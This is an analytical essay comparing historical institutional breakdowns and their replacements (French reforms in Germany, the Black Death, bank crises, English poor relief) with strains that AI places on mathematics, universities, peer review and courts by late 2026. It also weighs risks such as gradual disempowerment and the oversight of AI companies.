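Eichengreen and Ritschl also compared growth across western Europe. Countries that had suffered larger falls in output grew faster afterwards, and so did countries with more farm workers who could move into industry. After allowing for both factors, they found that Germany's growth was no longer clearly unusual.

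The old interests also survived. The Americans permanently split up the chemical giant IG Farben, but their break-up of the big banks did not last. The regional pieces of Deutsche Bank kept a joint shadow board and later merged again. Heavy industry delayed an anti-cartel law until 1957, and the law exempted large parts of the economy. Collective bargaining also returned quickly. Paqué (1994), in *The Causes of Post-War Slumps and Miracles*, found that the major interest groups soon regained their strength and did not represent a much broader share of society than before. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that this continuity helped the recovery.

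Japan fits Olson somewhat better. The American occupiers ended family control of the *zaibatsu*, the conglomerates that had dominated industry, and forced landlords to give up most of their rented land. But Dower writes in *The Useful War* that the purge of wartime leaders had little long-term effect on who held influence, except in the military officer corps. *The Structural Reforms on the Japanese Corporate Finance and Governance System* adds that state officials largely kept their pre-war policy of managing the economy through cartels and compulsory trade associations.

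Breakdown can also strengthen a special interest. German princes took over the monasteries' wealth, and the American bank panics helped small local banks win deposit insurance, which protected them from larger rivals. In 1814 Parliament repealed England's old apprenticeship rules, which weakened organised workers and strengthened their employers. Olson's theory explains why established groups resist change, but not why the group that gains from their fall should be any better.

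### The French occupation of Germany

An earlier occupation gives Olson's theory better support. French revolutionary armies held the German lands west of the Rhine by 1795, and Napoleon later ruled much of north-western Germany through satellite states. The French abolished guilds and what remained of serfdom, and made nobles and commoners equal before the law.

Acemoglu and Cantoni (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, a paper written with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, treat these reforms as a natural experiment. They argue that the French chose territory for military and ideological reasons, and not because it was about to industrialise. They followed 19 German territories between 1700 and 1900. The French had ruled eight of them for between three and 19 years. Because nobody measured national income at the time, the researchers used the share of people living in towns of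 more than 5,000. These are the averages for the 13 territories west of the river Elbe:

| Year | Urban share, occupied territories | Urban share, other territories |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| 1800 | 11.8 per cent | 8.5 per cent |
| 1850 | 15.0 per cent | 12.4 per cent |
| 1875 | 28.7 per cent | 22.2 per cent |
| 1900 | 43.6 per cent | 35.6 per cent |

In their main estimate, Acemoglu and Cantoni find that each year of French rule added about 0.63 percentage points to the share of a territory's population living in cities by 1900. That comes to 12 points for the Rhineland, which the French ruled for 19 years, and about 4 for Westphalia, which they ruled for six. Leaving out the Ruhr coalfield made little difference to the estimate. The benefit appeared only after 1850, and Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that open access to trades and equal laws mattered most once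 industrial technology reached Germany.

The benefits of French occupation are statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis, and faster growth would not show that the occupation was worth the plunder and suffering it brought. The averages are another reason for doubt, because the occupied territories were already 3.3 percentage points more urban than the others in 1800, when the French had reformed only the lands west of the Rhine, and only for about five years. By 1850 that gap had shrunk slightly.

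Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reply that the study has many of its dates wrong. They leave out the abolition of serfdom, which had practically vanished from western Germany before the French came, and correct 31 of the 57 dates for the remaining reforms. The table shows how long the average reform had been in force by 1850:

| Territories | Original dates | Corrected dates |
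|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 32.4 years | 32.8 years |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 years | 28.5 years |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 years | 32.0 years |

On the corrected dates, places the French never ruled reformed almost as early as those they did. Part of the change comes from counting other laws, such as a Prussian edict of 1807, as equivalent to the French civil code. That is a judgement, but a reasonable one if the edict had much the same effect on who could own land or start a business.

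Kopsidis and Bromley think that coal and earlier industry explain Germany's growth better, and they doubt that such short occupations could change how people behaved. They overstate the second point. They say that only 5 per cent of Germans lived under French rule for more than six years, but the populations in their own table imply about 14 per cent.

Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, reanalysed the original data with a method suited to so few territories. The plausible effect of 19 years of French rule on the urban share in 1900 ranged from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 41, so the data cannot show whether the French helped. Edwards also studied about 440 Prussian counties, using teachers' incomes, tax payments, wages, jobs outside farming and the size of towns. The west of Prussia was richer than the east before the French arrived, and 204 of the 238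 counties they controlled were in the west. After allowing for this and other regional differences, he found no sign that French rule had helped. But French rule and western location overlap so much that they are hard to separate, and the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

Patent data are more favourable to the French reforms. In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, Donges, Meier and Silva (2023) found that the counties occupied longest later had more than twice as many patents per person as unoccupied ones. The civil code and the end of guilds and trade licences seem to have mattered most. But the longest occupation was in the Rhineland, which already had nine of Prussia's 16 industrial regions in about 1800, so some of this lead may predate the reforms. The reforms may have helped, but the studies together don't prove it.

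Even a large benefit would be weak evidence that breakdown itself helps, because the French also replaced the old rules with new ones. They opened a commercial court in Aachen in 1794, and the Rhineland had the French civil code by 1802, seven years after the guilds were abolished. After Napoleon's defeat, the new system's survival also depended on who wanted to keep it. When Prussia took over the Rhineland, business people and other members of a new elite there fought successfully to keep the French codes. In Hanover and Brunswick, the old rulers returned and, according to Acemoglu and Cantoni, reversed most of the reforms.

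### The Black Death and critical junctures

Another explanation is that a society's condition before the shock decides the result. Economists and political scientists call a shock a *critical juncture* if small differences between societies become large and lasting after it. Their usual example is the Black Death, the plague that killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351.

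The survivors' labour was suddenly scarce, so peasants could demand higher pay or leave for a lord who offered better terms. But lords also had more reason to stop them, because a runaway was much harder to replace. In 1351 the English Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level. The attempt largely failed, a great revolt followed in 1381, and serfdom had almost disappeared from England by about 1500.

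East of the Elbe, by contrast, lords tied many peasants to their estates from the sixteenth century and demanded more unpaid work, a change historians call the "second serfdom". In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that eastern lords were only slightly stronger than western ones when the plague struck, and eastern towns only slightly weaker, but that these small differences let the eastern lords win the struggle over scarce labour. Later, growing demand for grain in western Europe made their estates more profitable and gave them more reason to keep workers in place.

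Historians dispute almost every part of this story:

- **Population or power.** An older view held that falling population freed peasants by making them valuable. The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that the same fall came before opposite results in east and west, so the balance of power between lords and villages must have decided the matter.
- **How weak the eastern villages were.** Brenner thought they were poorly organised because lords had directed their settlement. Heide Wunder replied that many of them had strong communities of their own.
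- **Timing.** The second serfdom took hold more than a century after the plague. Grain exports and wars came in between, and rulers gave landlords privileges in return for money and soldiers. The plague may have had little to do with it.
- **How harsh eastern serfdom became.** Edwards describes heavy labour dues and tight limits on movement. Kopsidis and Bromley say that by the late eighteenth century most dependent peasants even east of the Elbe had strong rights to their farms.

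The long delay makes the Black Death a weak example, but the idea fits some better-documented cases. Danatbank's collapse helped the Nazis most in cities where anti-Semitic parties had already won votes. England could create a national system of poor relief in 1598 partly because every village already belonged to a parish that could collect a tax.

A society's history affects how likely it is to get better institutions after a breakdown, but accidents and decisions can still change the outcome. Chance outbreaks of plague influenced which German cities passed new laws, and in Mississippi a bank's survival depended partly on which reserve bank served it.

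Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out a decisive difference. A historian who knows that serfdom hardened in the east will look for signs of weakness in eastern towns, and will probably find some. To test the idea properly, someone would have to say before a shock which differences will matter.

### What builders needed

The cases also suggest that four conditions are important for building a better successor: organised people who can apply pressure by voting, striking, rioting or withholding money; funds they can seize, raise or borrow; a model to copy; and a state that can enforce the new rules.

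| Case | Organised people with leverage | Money | Model to copy | State able to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cities | Citizens who could riot | Church income | Wittenberg's law | Yes, the city council |
| Lands of Protestant princes | Mainly the prince | Church land | The city laws | Yes |
| English poor relief | Hardly any of the poor | A new tax | London and Norwich | Yes, through the parishes |
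| Control of books | Churches, printers and scholars | Church funds and book sales | Few | Only inside each ruler's borders |
| Work rules and relief in England | Workers, but weak until the 1870s | Taxes and contributions | German social insurance, by 1911 | Yes, once inspectors existed |
| Water and sewers | Reformers, against thrifty voters | Loans and local taxes | Few | Weak until 1875 |
| American banks, 1930–1934 | Small banks and their savers | Public funds and bank fees | State schemes that had failed | Yes |
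| Germany after 1931 | Democratic parties, until the Nazis banned them | Public funds | None needed for the mergers | Yes |
| American banks after 2008 | Critics of the banks, briefly | Banks' own capital | Earlier capital rules | Yes |
| Asante and Dahomey | Chiefs and kings with armies | Gold and captives | Older neighbouring states | Yes |
| Communities that slave raiders attacked | No | Little except captives | Walls and alliances | No |
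| Edward River | Residents had little leverage | Church and state funds | Missions elsewhere | Yes, but outsiders ran it |
| American local news | Scattered readers | Donations and some tax credits | Non-profit news sites | Hardly involved |

Whom a replacement institution serves seems to depend most on who has leverage. Citizens in the German cities could frighten their councils, and they got schools and audited relief. In the princes' lands, where people lacked that leverage, much of the money went into palaces. At Edward River, the residents got an institution that outsiders designed and ran.

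Two cases don't fit the link between political power and better institutions. The Elizabethan poor had almost no political power, yet Parliament eventually guaranteed them relief, perhaps because property owners feared disorder. Power also helps only if people use it to demand a replacement for the institution that failed. In the industrial towns, many voters opposed sewers that would have protected their own children, and national law had to overrule them.

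Money better explains how quickly replacements came. German councils could redirect Church income almost at once. The English crown sold most of the monastic land, so Parliament took decades to replace the lost income with a tax. American local news has plenty of qualified people but too little money to pay them. The princes were an exception, because they had ample funds but built few schools.

Having a model to copy was useful but not essential. Reformers carried draft laws from one German city to the next, which helped the changes spread quickly. English towns had few modern sewers to copy but still built their own, though slowly. Deposit insurance had failed in the American states but worked much better nationally, because a national fund could survive a bad harvest in one state.

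Most of the successor institutions that worked relied on a state that could enforce their rules. The raided communities of West Africa had no such state, so a village that refused to trade in captives could not make its neighbours refuse too. The Royal Society's journal worked without enforcement because scholars wanted to publish in it, and English newspapers did because readers bought them. A strong state did not guarantee a better institution, since Nazi Germany and the princes both had one.

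These conditions fit the cases partly because they were chosen in hindsight. With thirteen cases and four conditions, a determined writer can explain away any exception, as the remark about frightened property owners shows. It is also easy to infer from people's success that they had leverage. The fairest test would be to record who can strike, vote or withhold money when a breakdown happens, then check the result thirty years later. Until someone does that, the four conditions are reasonable things to look for, but unproven.

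### Reform without breakdown

If better institutions depend mainly on organised people, money and a capable state, a society might get them without losing the old ones first. The linen districts of Westphalia in north-western Germany are a small test of this.

In the eighteenth century, landlords and village communities in Ravensberg and neighbouring Osnabrück controlled how people used land and who could work in rural industry. Prussia, which ruled Ravensberg, abolished this system there in 1770 without a revolution or invasion. Osnabrück kept it until 1810, by which time the French had taken over. Around 1850 Ravensberg moved successfully from cottage linen to factories, while most other linen districts in Westphalia lost their industry. Edwards reports that historians attribute this success partly to the early reform and partly to lax enforcement of a rule that weavers had to sell through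 inspection offices in the towns, which let illegal traders flourish. We cannot separate the two causes by comparing one pair of neighbours, but Ravensberg clearly did no worse for reforming in peacetime.

Olson described how a wider market can weaken entrenched groups without violence. A guild can keep prices high only while its customers have nowhere else to buy. When 18 German states formed a customs union in 1834, goods could move freely between them, and a town's guild could no longer shut out cheaper producers from elsewhere. Resources cites the union and the European Common Market of the 1960s as examples of fast growth after a market widened. Kopsidis and Bromley, who disagree with Acemoglu and Cantoni about almost everything else, also count the customs union among the reforms that removed the old restrictions.

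Some peaceful reforms did at least as well as replacements that followed a collapse. Canada's branch banks survived the Depression, and Manchester had clean water long before the law required it. Each success has another possible explanation, such as Manchester's wealth, but neither case supports the claim that the old system had to fail first.

Prussia is the best counterexample. Its officials had debated abolishing serfdom and loosening the guilds since the later eighteenth century, but they acted only after France crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Prussia formally abolished serfdom in 1807 and ended the guilds' power to restrict trades in 1810. The defeat was apparently necessary to force these reforms, but the state survived it and still had officials who could draft the laws and carry them out.

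Peaceful change was also slow for the people at the bottom. Prussian serfs were free on paper in 1807, but many waited until about 1850 to escape forced labour and their landlord's court and to own their land. That is nearly as long as English towns waited for a legal right to clean water. Keeping an old institution until a new one replaces it is better than having none if the old one still feeds paupers or protects savings, but it did not help serfs, because serfdom was what they were waiting to escape.

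## Whether the historical pattern holds for AI

By December 2026 AI had put serious strain on research mathematics, universities, peer review and the courts, but all four were still doing most of their work. If any of them fails, the people who rebuild it will face two problems that earlier reformers mostly did not. AI is changing much faster than earlier technologies did, and it may eventually weaken ordinary people's power to demand something better. But AI could also make new institutions cheaper to run.

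### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good first case because the changes there have exact dates and mathematicians have written down their reactions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given its model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent, for very roughly $100 to $1,000 each. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others.

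Research mathematics establishes which statements are true, explains why they are true, trains new mathematicians, and decides who gets credit and a post. AI now does the first of these faster than people ever did, but the others have not kept up. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The announcement was four pages long, and the proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Mathematicians can therefore know that the hypothesis is true without yet understanding why.

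Twenty-five Fields medallists had warned about this in September, in a declaration published on Tao's blog (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After a person proves a theorem, mathematicians usually spend years giving talks about the proof and simplifying it, until a student can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies which solve problems in bulk will leave nobody to do that slower work. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

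Some mathematicians think this defends a way of life more than mathematics itself. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), points out that people already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI-generated proofs. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs and often confuse that fear with the aims of their subject. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to leave problems unsolved for the sake of it. Both have a point, but groups of interpreters need salaries, and universities have mostly paid people to prove things.

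Early-career researchers have the most to lose. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Those respondents may still stay, and because the survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, worried people may have been more likely to reply. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release.

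Their comments explain how the damage could happen. One respondent noted that $2,000 of AI use for a professor is much cheaper than a postdoc on $40,000 a year, and did not trust administrators to choose well. Another got a first paper and a mentor by doing a tedious calculation for an older student, which AI could now do easily. If supervisors stop handing out such work, the field will produce more theorems than ever but lose part of its training system.

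Checking papers is a further problem. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. It is part of a series prompted by a change in workload: papers now take little effort to produce but still take a lot of work to referee. If each of OpenAI's manuscripts took a referee 20 hours, the whole set would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Software reduces that load, since 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but a referee must still judge whether a result matters and how it fits with earlier work.

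Nobody has settled who should get credit for mathematics done with AI. OpenAI signs its papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans. The human share can be hard to measure. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his own, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems.

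Hiring committees can no longer learn much about a candidate by counting papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring. They also sketch a research laboratory in which people think together and check what AI produces. These are sensible designs for a successor, and they appeared before the old system stopped working. But talks and oral examinations take far more of a committee's time than reading a list of publications, and a department that expects its budget to shrink may not want to pay for them.

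### Universities, peer review and courts

A strained institution does its job late, expensively or badly, whereas a broken one can no longer do it. In universities, the essay written at home is already broken as a method of assessment. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, secretly submitted answers written entirely by AI in five psychology modules at a British university. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the AI answers and graded them about half a classification higher than those of real students. AI has improved enormously since, and a good essay written at home is therefore no longer evidence that the student can write one.

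Universities can still find out what students know by watching them work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of the blue booklets American students use for handwritten exams had risen 80 per cent over two academic years at Berkeley's campus store. Supervised exams can't test everything a long essay does, but they give universities a fallback.

Universities have adapted to a similar shock before. Medieval professors dictated and students copied because books were scarce. Ulm (2026), in *Gutenberg, or How the Curriculum Broke (and Reassembled Itself)*, describes how printing undermined this method, as students arrived with their own copies and noticed where the professor and the text disagreed. Professors first responded with bans and censures, but over time the universities taught students to compare texts and judge between them. The essay is a sketch with no measurements,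 but it offers a useful counterexample to the idea that a technology which ruins a teaching method must ruin the university. The parallel with AI is limited, however, because AI can do students' reading for them and printing could not.

The evidence on peer review is newer and less reliable. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Nature, November 2025) reported that the company Pangram Labs had classed 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading AI conference as entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, and AI researchers probably use AI more than historians do. An AI review may also be a good one. But a journal's approval is supposed to mean that someone competent has read the paper and will vouch for it, which is no longer true if reviewers leave the whole task to AI.

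Courts look sturdier. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and by late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving similar inventions. Opposing lawyers and judges caught these errors, so the courts' ordinary checks were working, although nobody knows how many they missed. A few hundred such filings, among the millions of cases that courts hear each year, are far from a breakdown in which people with good claims can no longer get judgments.

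### How much time there is

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, based on the time it takes skilled humans, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, on its largely software tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours.

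The gaps in the historical cases were much longer. The United States took about three years to get from the first bank panic of 1930 to deposit insurance, one of the fastest repairs on record. Ten doublings fit into three years, and they would turn 27 hours into nearly 14 years of full-time work, though the trend may well break before then. Even if it does, rules written for this year's AI may not suit next year's. English reformers didn't have this problem, because cholera spread the same way in 1875 as in 1848, so a sewer designed for 1848 still worked in 1875.

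A model's capabilities are a poor guide to how quickly it will affect institutions, though. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a tax department that tried a system for spotting fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged did not exist, but follow-up was slow and patchy because the department had no procedure for acting on the warnings. Such delays are frustrating when AI could help, but they also give everyone more time to adapt.

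Governments can move quickly when they know what they want to build. Congress, for example, passed emergency currency rules seven months after the panic of 1907. There is much less agreement about what AI rules should do, and the European Union has recently slowed down. An amendment to its AI Act postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). If METR's trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will double four times during the delay.

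### Whether people keep their leverage

In most of the cases that turned out well, people could put pressure on those in power. German citizens rioted, and English workers went on strike and later voted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take away much of this power even if no AI rebels. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it, and they will have less reason to care what people want. These effects also reinforce each other, because a company that earns money from AI can spend some of it on changing the law.

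Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day and meeting the strikers' demands would cost $200,000 a day, so the company should settle. If AI can keep nine tenths of the work going, the strike costs only $100,000 a day, and the company can afford to refuse indefinitely.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from history. European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their factories. Carvalho argues that AI makes protest harder, citing research on China which found that local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems were effective against protest. He also expects the power to strike to pass from workers to the companies that supply AI, which will be able to cut off a whole country. Something close to this has already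 happened by government order. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, by Weyl, Evans and White, reports that in 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

England's handloom weavers are the best precedent for these fears. Once mills no longer needed them, their petitions for a minimum wage failed. But the factories also created a new workforce that could strike, and its members eventually won the rights that the weavers had asked for. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI not creating a new group of indispensable workers. That is plausible if AI and robots can do almost every job, but much less so if a few essential jobs still need people, because even a small group doing essential work can have a lot of leverage.

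Citizens' right to vote does not legally depend on their being useful, so a government that stopped needing their work would still have to win elections. Elections are a weaker protection where politicians can ignore or abolish them, as happened in Germany in 1933. Norway offers some reassurance, because it has drawn huge revenues from oil without becoming a dictatorship, but it was a well-established democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that people would do best to secure their rights while employers and governments still need their work.

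More hopefully, AI could act for ordinary people. If everybody had a capable and loyal AI adviser, voters would notice sooner that they were losing influence, and scattered groups such as newspaper readers could organise easily. This would weaken Olson's point that large groups struggle to act together. The advisers would not help much if the richest side could always afford better advice, or if the other side no longer needed anything that the organised group could withhold.

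### Who would pay

German councils rebuilt quickly because they could redirect Church income. AI could create far more wealth than the Church ever had, but governments may find it hard to tax. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. Carvalho expects that if AI replaces many workers, this revenue will fall just as more people need support.

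He suggests that governments will then have to tax companies and capital, and will depend on the AI industry's goodwill to do it. Countries other than the United States will find this even harder, because an American company can move its profits to a tax haven. In his most extreme example, a rich family converts its car factory to make household robots, which cook, clean and grow food on the family's land. Nobody buys or sells anything, so there is no transaction to tax. A government could tax the land and the factory instead, so the problem is more whether it has the political power to do so than whether there is anything to tax.

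### When many institutions fail at once

Reformers in the past relied heavily on institutions that still worked. When the Church lost its monopoly in Germany, the city councils survived. When American banks failed in 1933, Congress could still insure deposits. But in the raided communities of West Africa, so much failed together that hardly anyone was left to rebuild. AI strains courts, universities and the press in the same few years, and each of them normally helps to repair the others. Reporters expose bad courts, and universities train the judges.

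Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, use a successful case to make the same point, that an institution usually adapts along with the institutions around it. Corporations could finance industry during the Industrial Revolution, but they relied on fire insurers to make large factories an acceptable risk.

Weyl and colleagues offer several models to copy, including the American reforms that followed the Gilded Age, the international financial bodies that 44 countries designed at Bretton Woods, and the open standards process that helped the internet grow. They also describe Taiwan, where protesters occupied the legislature for three weeks in 2014 over a trade deal with China. The government later adopted online tools for finding statements that opposing groups agree on.

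These cases are all successes chosen in hindsight, so they show what is possible, not what is likely. India is the most instructive because Weyl and colleagues are frank about its failures. Its digital identity system covers more than 1.3 billion people and has helped hundreds of millions get bank services. It has also denied poor people food rations and pensions when it failed to recognise them. A government that copied the system quickly could easily forget to provide another way to claim benefits.

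### How AI could help with the rebuilding

In 1833 Parliament appointed four inspectors to monitor Britain's entire textile industry. A modern inspectorate with AI could read every factory's records each night and send its staff to the factories whose records looked suspicious. Easier monitoring would have helped almost every successor institution in the historical cases, from the German common chests to the Federal Reserve.

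Proof checking is the clearest example of AI helping to repair damage that AI caused. Models produce more proofs than people can referee, but they can also write many of those proofs in a form that a computer can verify. Few other institutions can verify claims this way. A court, for example, cannot run a program to find out whether a witness is honest.

Other tools could help strangers trust each other. Weyl and colleagues want credentials that let people prove they are real and unique without giving their names, and signed records of how a photograph or video was made. They point out that much of the technology is ready, but law and custom are further behind. To make bargaining easier, they propose that collecting societies, like those that pay royalties to musicians, should pay writers and other creators whose work trains AI. They argue that developers already have the information to set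 a price, because developers decide how much weight to give each source and can measure how much extra data improves a model.

If that worked, newspapers might recover some of the money they lost. But creators can't enforce a price unless they can refuse to sell, so they would first need courts or legislators to back them. The payments would also depend on a story's value to a model, so a report on a county zoning meeting might earn very little even if it matters a great deal to the county.

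Cheaper administration could harm people whose circumstances are unusual. Farrell and Shalizi, in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain that people who train statistical models for good average results accept worse results in rare situations, and that the models may give no warning when a situation is rare. Suppose an office handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 2,000 are unusual. A system that gets 99 per cent of the ordinary claims and 60 per cent of the unusual ones right makes 1,780 mistakes, while human staff who get 95 per cent of both kinds right make 5,000. But the system wrongly decides 800 of the unusual claims, compared with 100 for the staff. People with unusual claims would need a quick appeal to a human, and a government that adopts AI to save money may be tempted to cut those appeals.

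### States that grow too strong or too weak

Hammond's earlier essays forecast a government that shrinks until it can no longer protect anyone. In a later paper, Hammond, Bullock and Krier give equal weight to the opposite danger, that AI could let a government watch everybody and enforce every rule. AI could also give companies, criminals and others tools so powerful that governments lose control, and free societies have to avoid both outcomes.

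They expect the change to reach several levels of government, from single decisions to elections. Single decisions matter more than they seem to, because automating them removes the officials' objections that Hartzog and Silbey value. It also means that a ruler no longer needs thousands of people who might delay an order or resign. But officials who delay also obstruct good laws, as some did in England by keeping poor tenants off the voting register.

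Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, human oversight and new ways for citizens to take part. Their argument is a forecast based on theory, so it can't show which of the two dangers is closer for a particular country. Preparing for both is still good advice, because a government that knows about only one may make the other worse.

Nagar and Eaves treat AI as a critical juncture, like the Black Death, and expect it to widen institutional differences between countries more if it advances quickly and a few countries control it. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Meanwhile, 2.2 billion people are still offline, so some governments may be trying to get villages onto the internet while others write rules for AI agents.

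Old laws also shape the response. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright breaches but left up those reported as privacy breaches. American law gave the platforms a strong reason to act on copyright complaints but not on privacy complaints. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.

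If AI advanced slowly and spread widely, governments could learn from each other, much as German cities copied Wittenberg. This reasoning is persuasive, although it rests on examples and nobody has tested it. It may also be too pessimistic about countries trying different things, since one of them may find an arrangement worth copying. But if change is fast, the others may not have time to find out whether it works. Cheap AI models would help, and Carvalho notes that in January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made a less concentrated industry look more likely.

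### The comparison with colonised societies

Carvalho thinks the industrial revolution may be the wrong precedent for the worst case. He compares that case to what colonisers did to indigenous societies, which lost land, children, rituals and ways of making a living, until many people could neither keep up the old life nor succeed in the new one. He presents this as an unlikely extreme.

He describes a spiral in which people lose skills. A student who hears that AI writes better programs than 85 per cent of competitors has less reason to learn programming. The next group of programmers is then weaker, so companies rely on AI more. Younger people also have fewer skilled adults to learn from, and somebody who never did routine work, such as the tedious calculation that led to one mathematician's first paper, may never become good at advanced work.

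Some evidence supports the first step. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave Turkish secondary-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. The students did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than classmates who worked without the chatbot, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where neither group could use it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm. These results fall far short of showing a collapse in human ability, and Carvalho himself cites studies in which AI made workers more productive.

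The Cape York case also weakens the comparison, because steel axes did less lasting damage there than killings, the loss of land and rule by outsiders. A new tool on its own is therefore a poor parallel for colonisation. The parallel is much closer if a small group uses AI to take control of other people's land, income and government, and that is the part of Carvalho's argument to take most seriously.

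### New bodies to oversee AI

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. This is very fast by historical standards, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company that backed out would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

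AI audits could fail the way financial audits have. American companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and Enron's approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. The next year Congress created a board to inspect the auditors. AI auditors will need independence from the companies they audit, as well as the expertise to understand systems that their makers only partly understand.

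Governments have built testing bodies too. Nagar and Eaves regard Britain's AI Security Institute as the world's leading one, and it can share information with its American counterpart. But Britain set it up without legal powers to make companies hand over their models. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which came out of a summit, encourage organisations to publish data on how people use AI but do not require them to.

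According to Weyl and colleagues, European law requires labels on realistic AI-generated content, Californian law requires watermarks on it, and Chinese law requires signed consent from anyone a deepfake imitates. These laws help people know what they are looking at. But neither the laws nor the auditors will fix a university's exams or pay a local reporter, so the new bodies address only a small part of the strain on institutions.

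### The premises of the welcoming arguments

People who welcome a breakdown rely on eight claims about the past. The historical record supports some of them in particular places, but none everywhere. Most are still untested for AI, because it has not yet caused a major institution to break down and be replaced.

| Claim | In the historical cases | For AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The old institution could not have reformed in time. | Fails as a general rule. Ravensberg and Manchester reformed without a collapse, though Prussia acted only after a defeat. | Untested. Universities and mathematicians are still trying. |
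| The breakdown itself made room for something better. | Holds in part. It gave German citizens an opening, but Protestant cities that passed no new laws gained nothing measurable. | Untested. |
| The successor served at least as many people. | Holds for clean water and, in the end, English poor relief. Fails so far for American local news. | Untested. |
| The gap was short and its losses were small enough. | Fails for handloom weavers and for the children of industrial towns. Holds best for American bank deposits after 1934. | Untested. Reformers may have much less time. |
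| Competition and ordinary law put harms right as they appeared. | Mostly fails, because governments usually had to write new rules. English newspapers are an exception. | Untested. The White House accord relies on voluntary action. |
| Enough other institutions kept working. | Holds where rebuilding succeeded. Fails for the communities that slave raiders attacked. | Holds so far, but several are under strain together. |
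| People could hold private replacements to account. | Mostly fails. Private water companies had little reason to serve poor streets, and readers often can't tell who owns a partisan news site. | Untested. AI companies will hire their own auditors. |
| Good outcomes were typical. | Impossible to test with thirteen cases that nobody chose at random. | Untested. |
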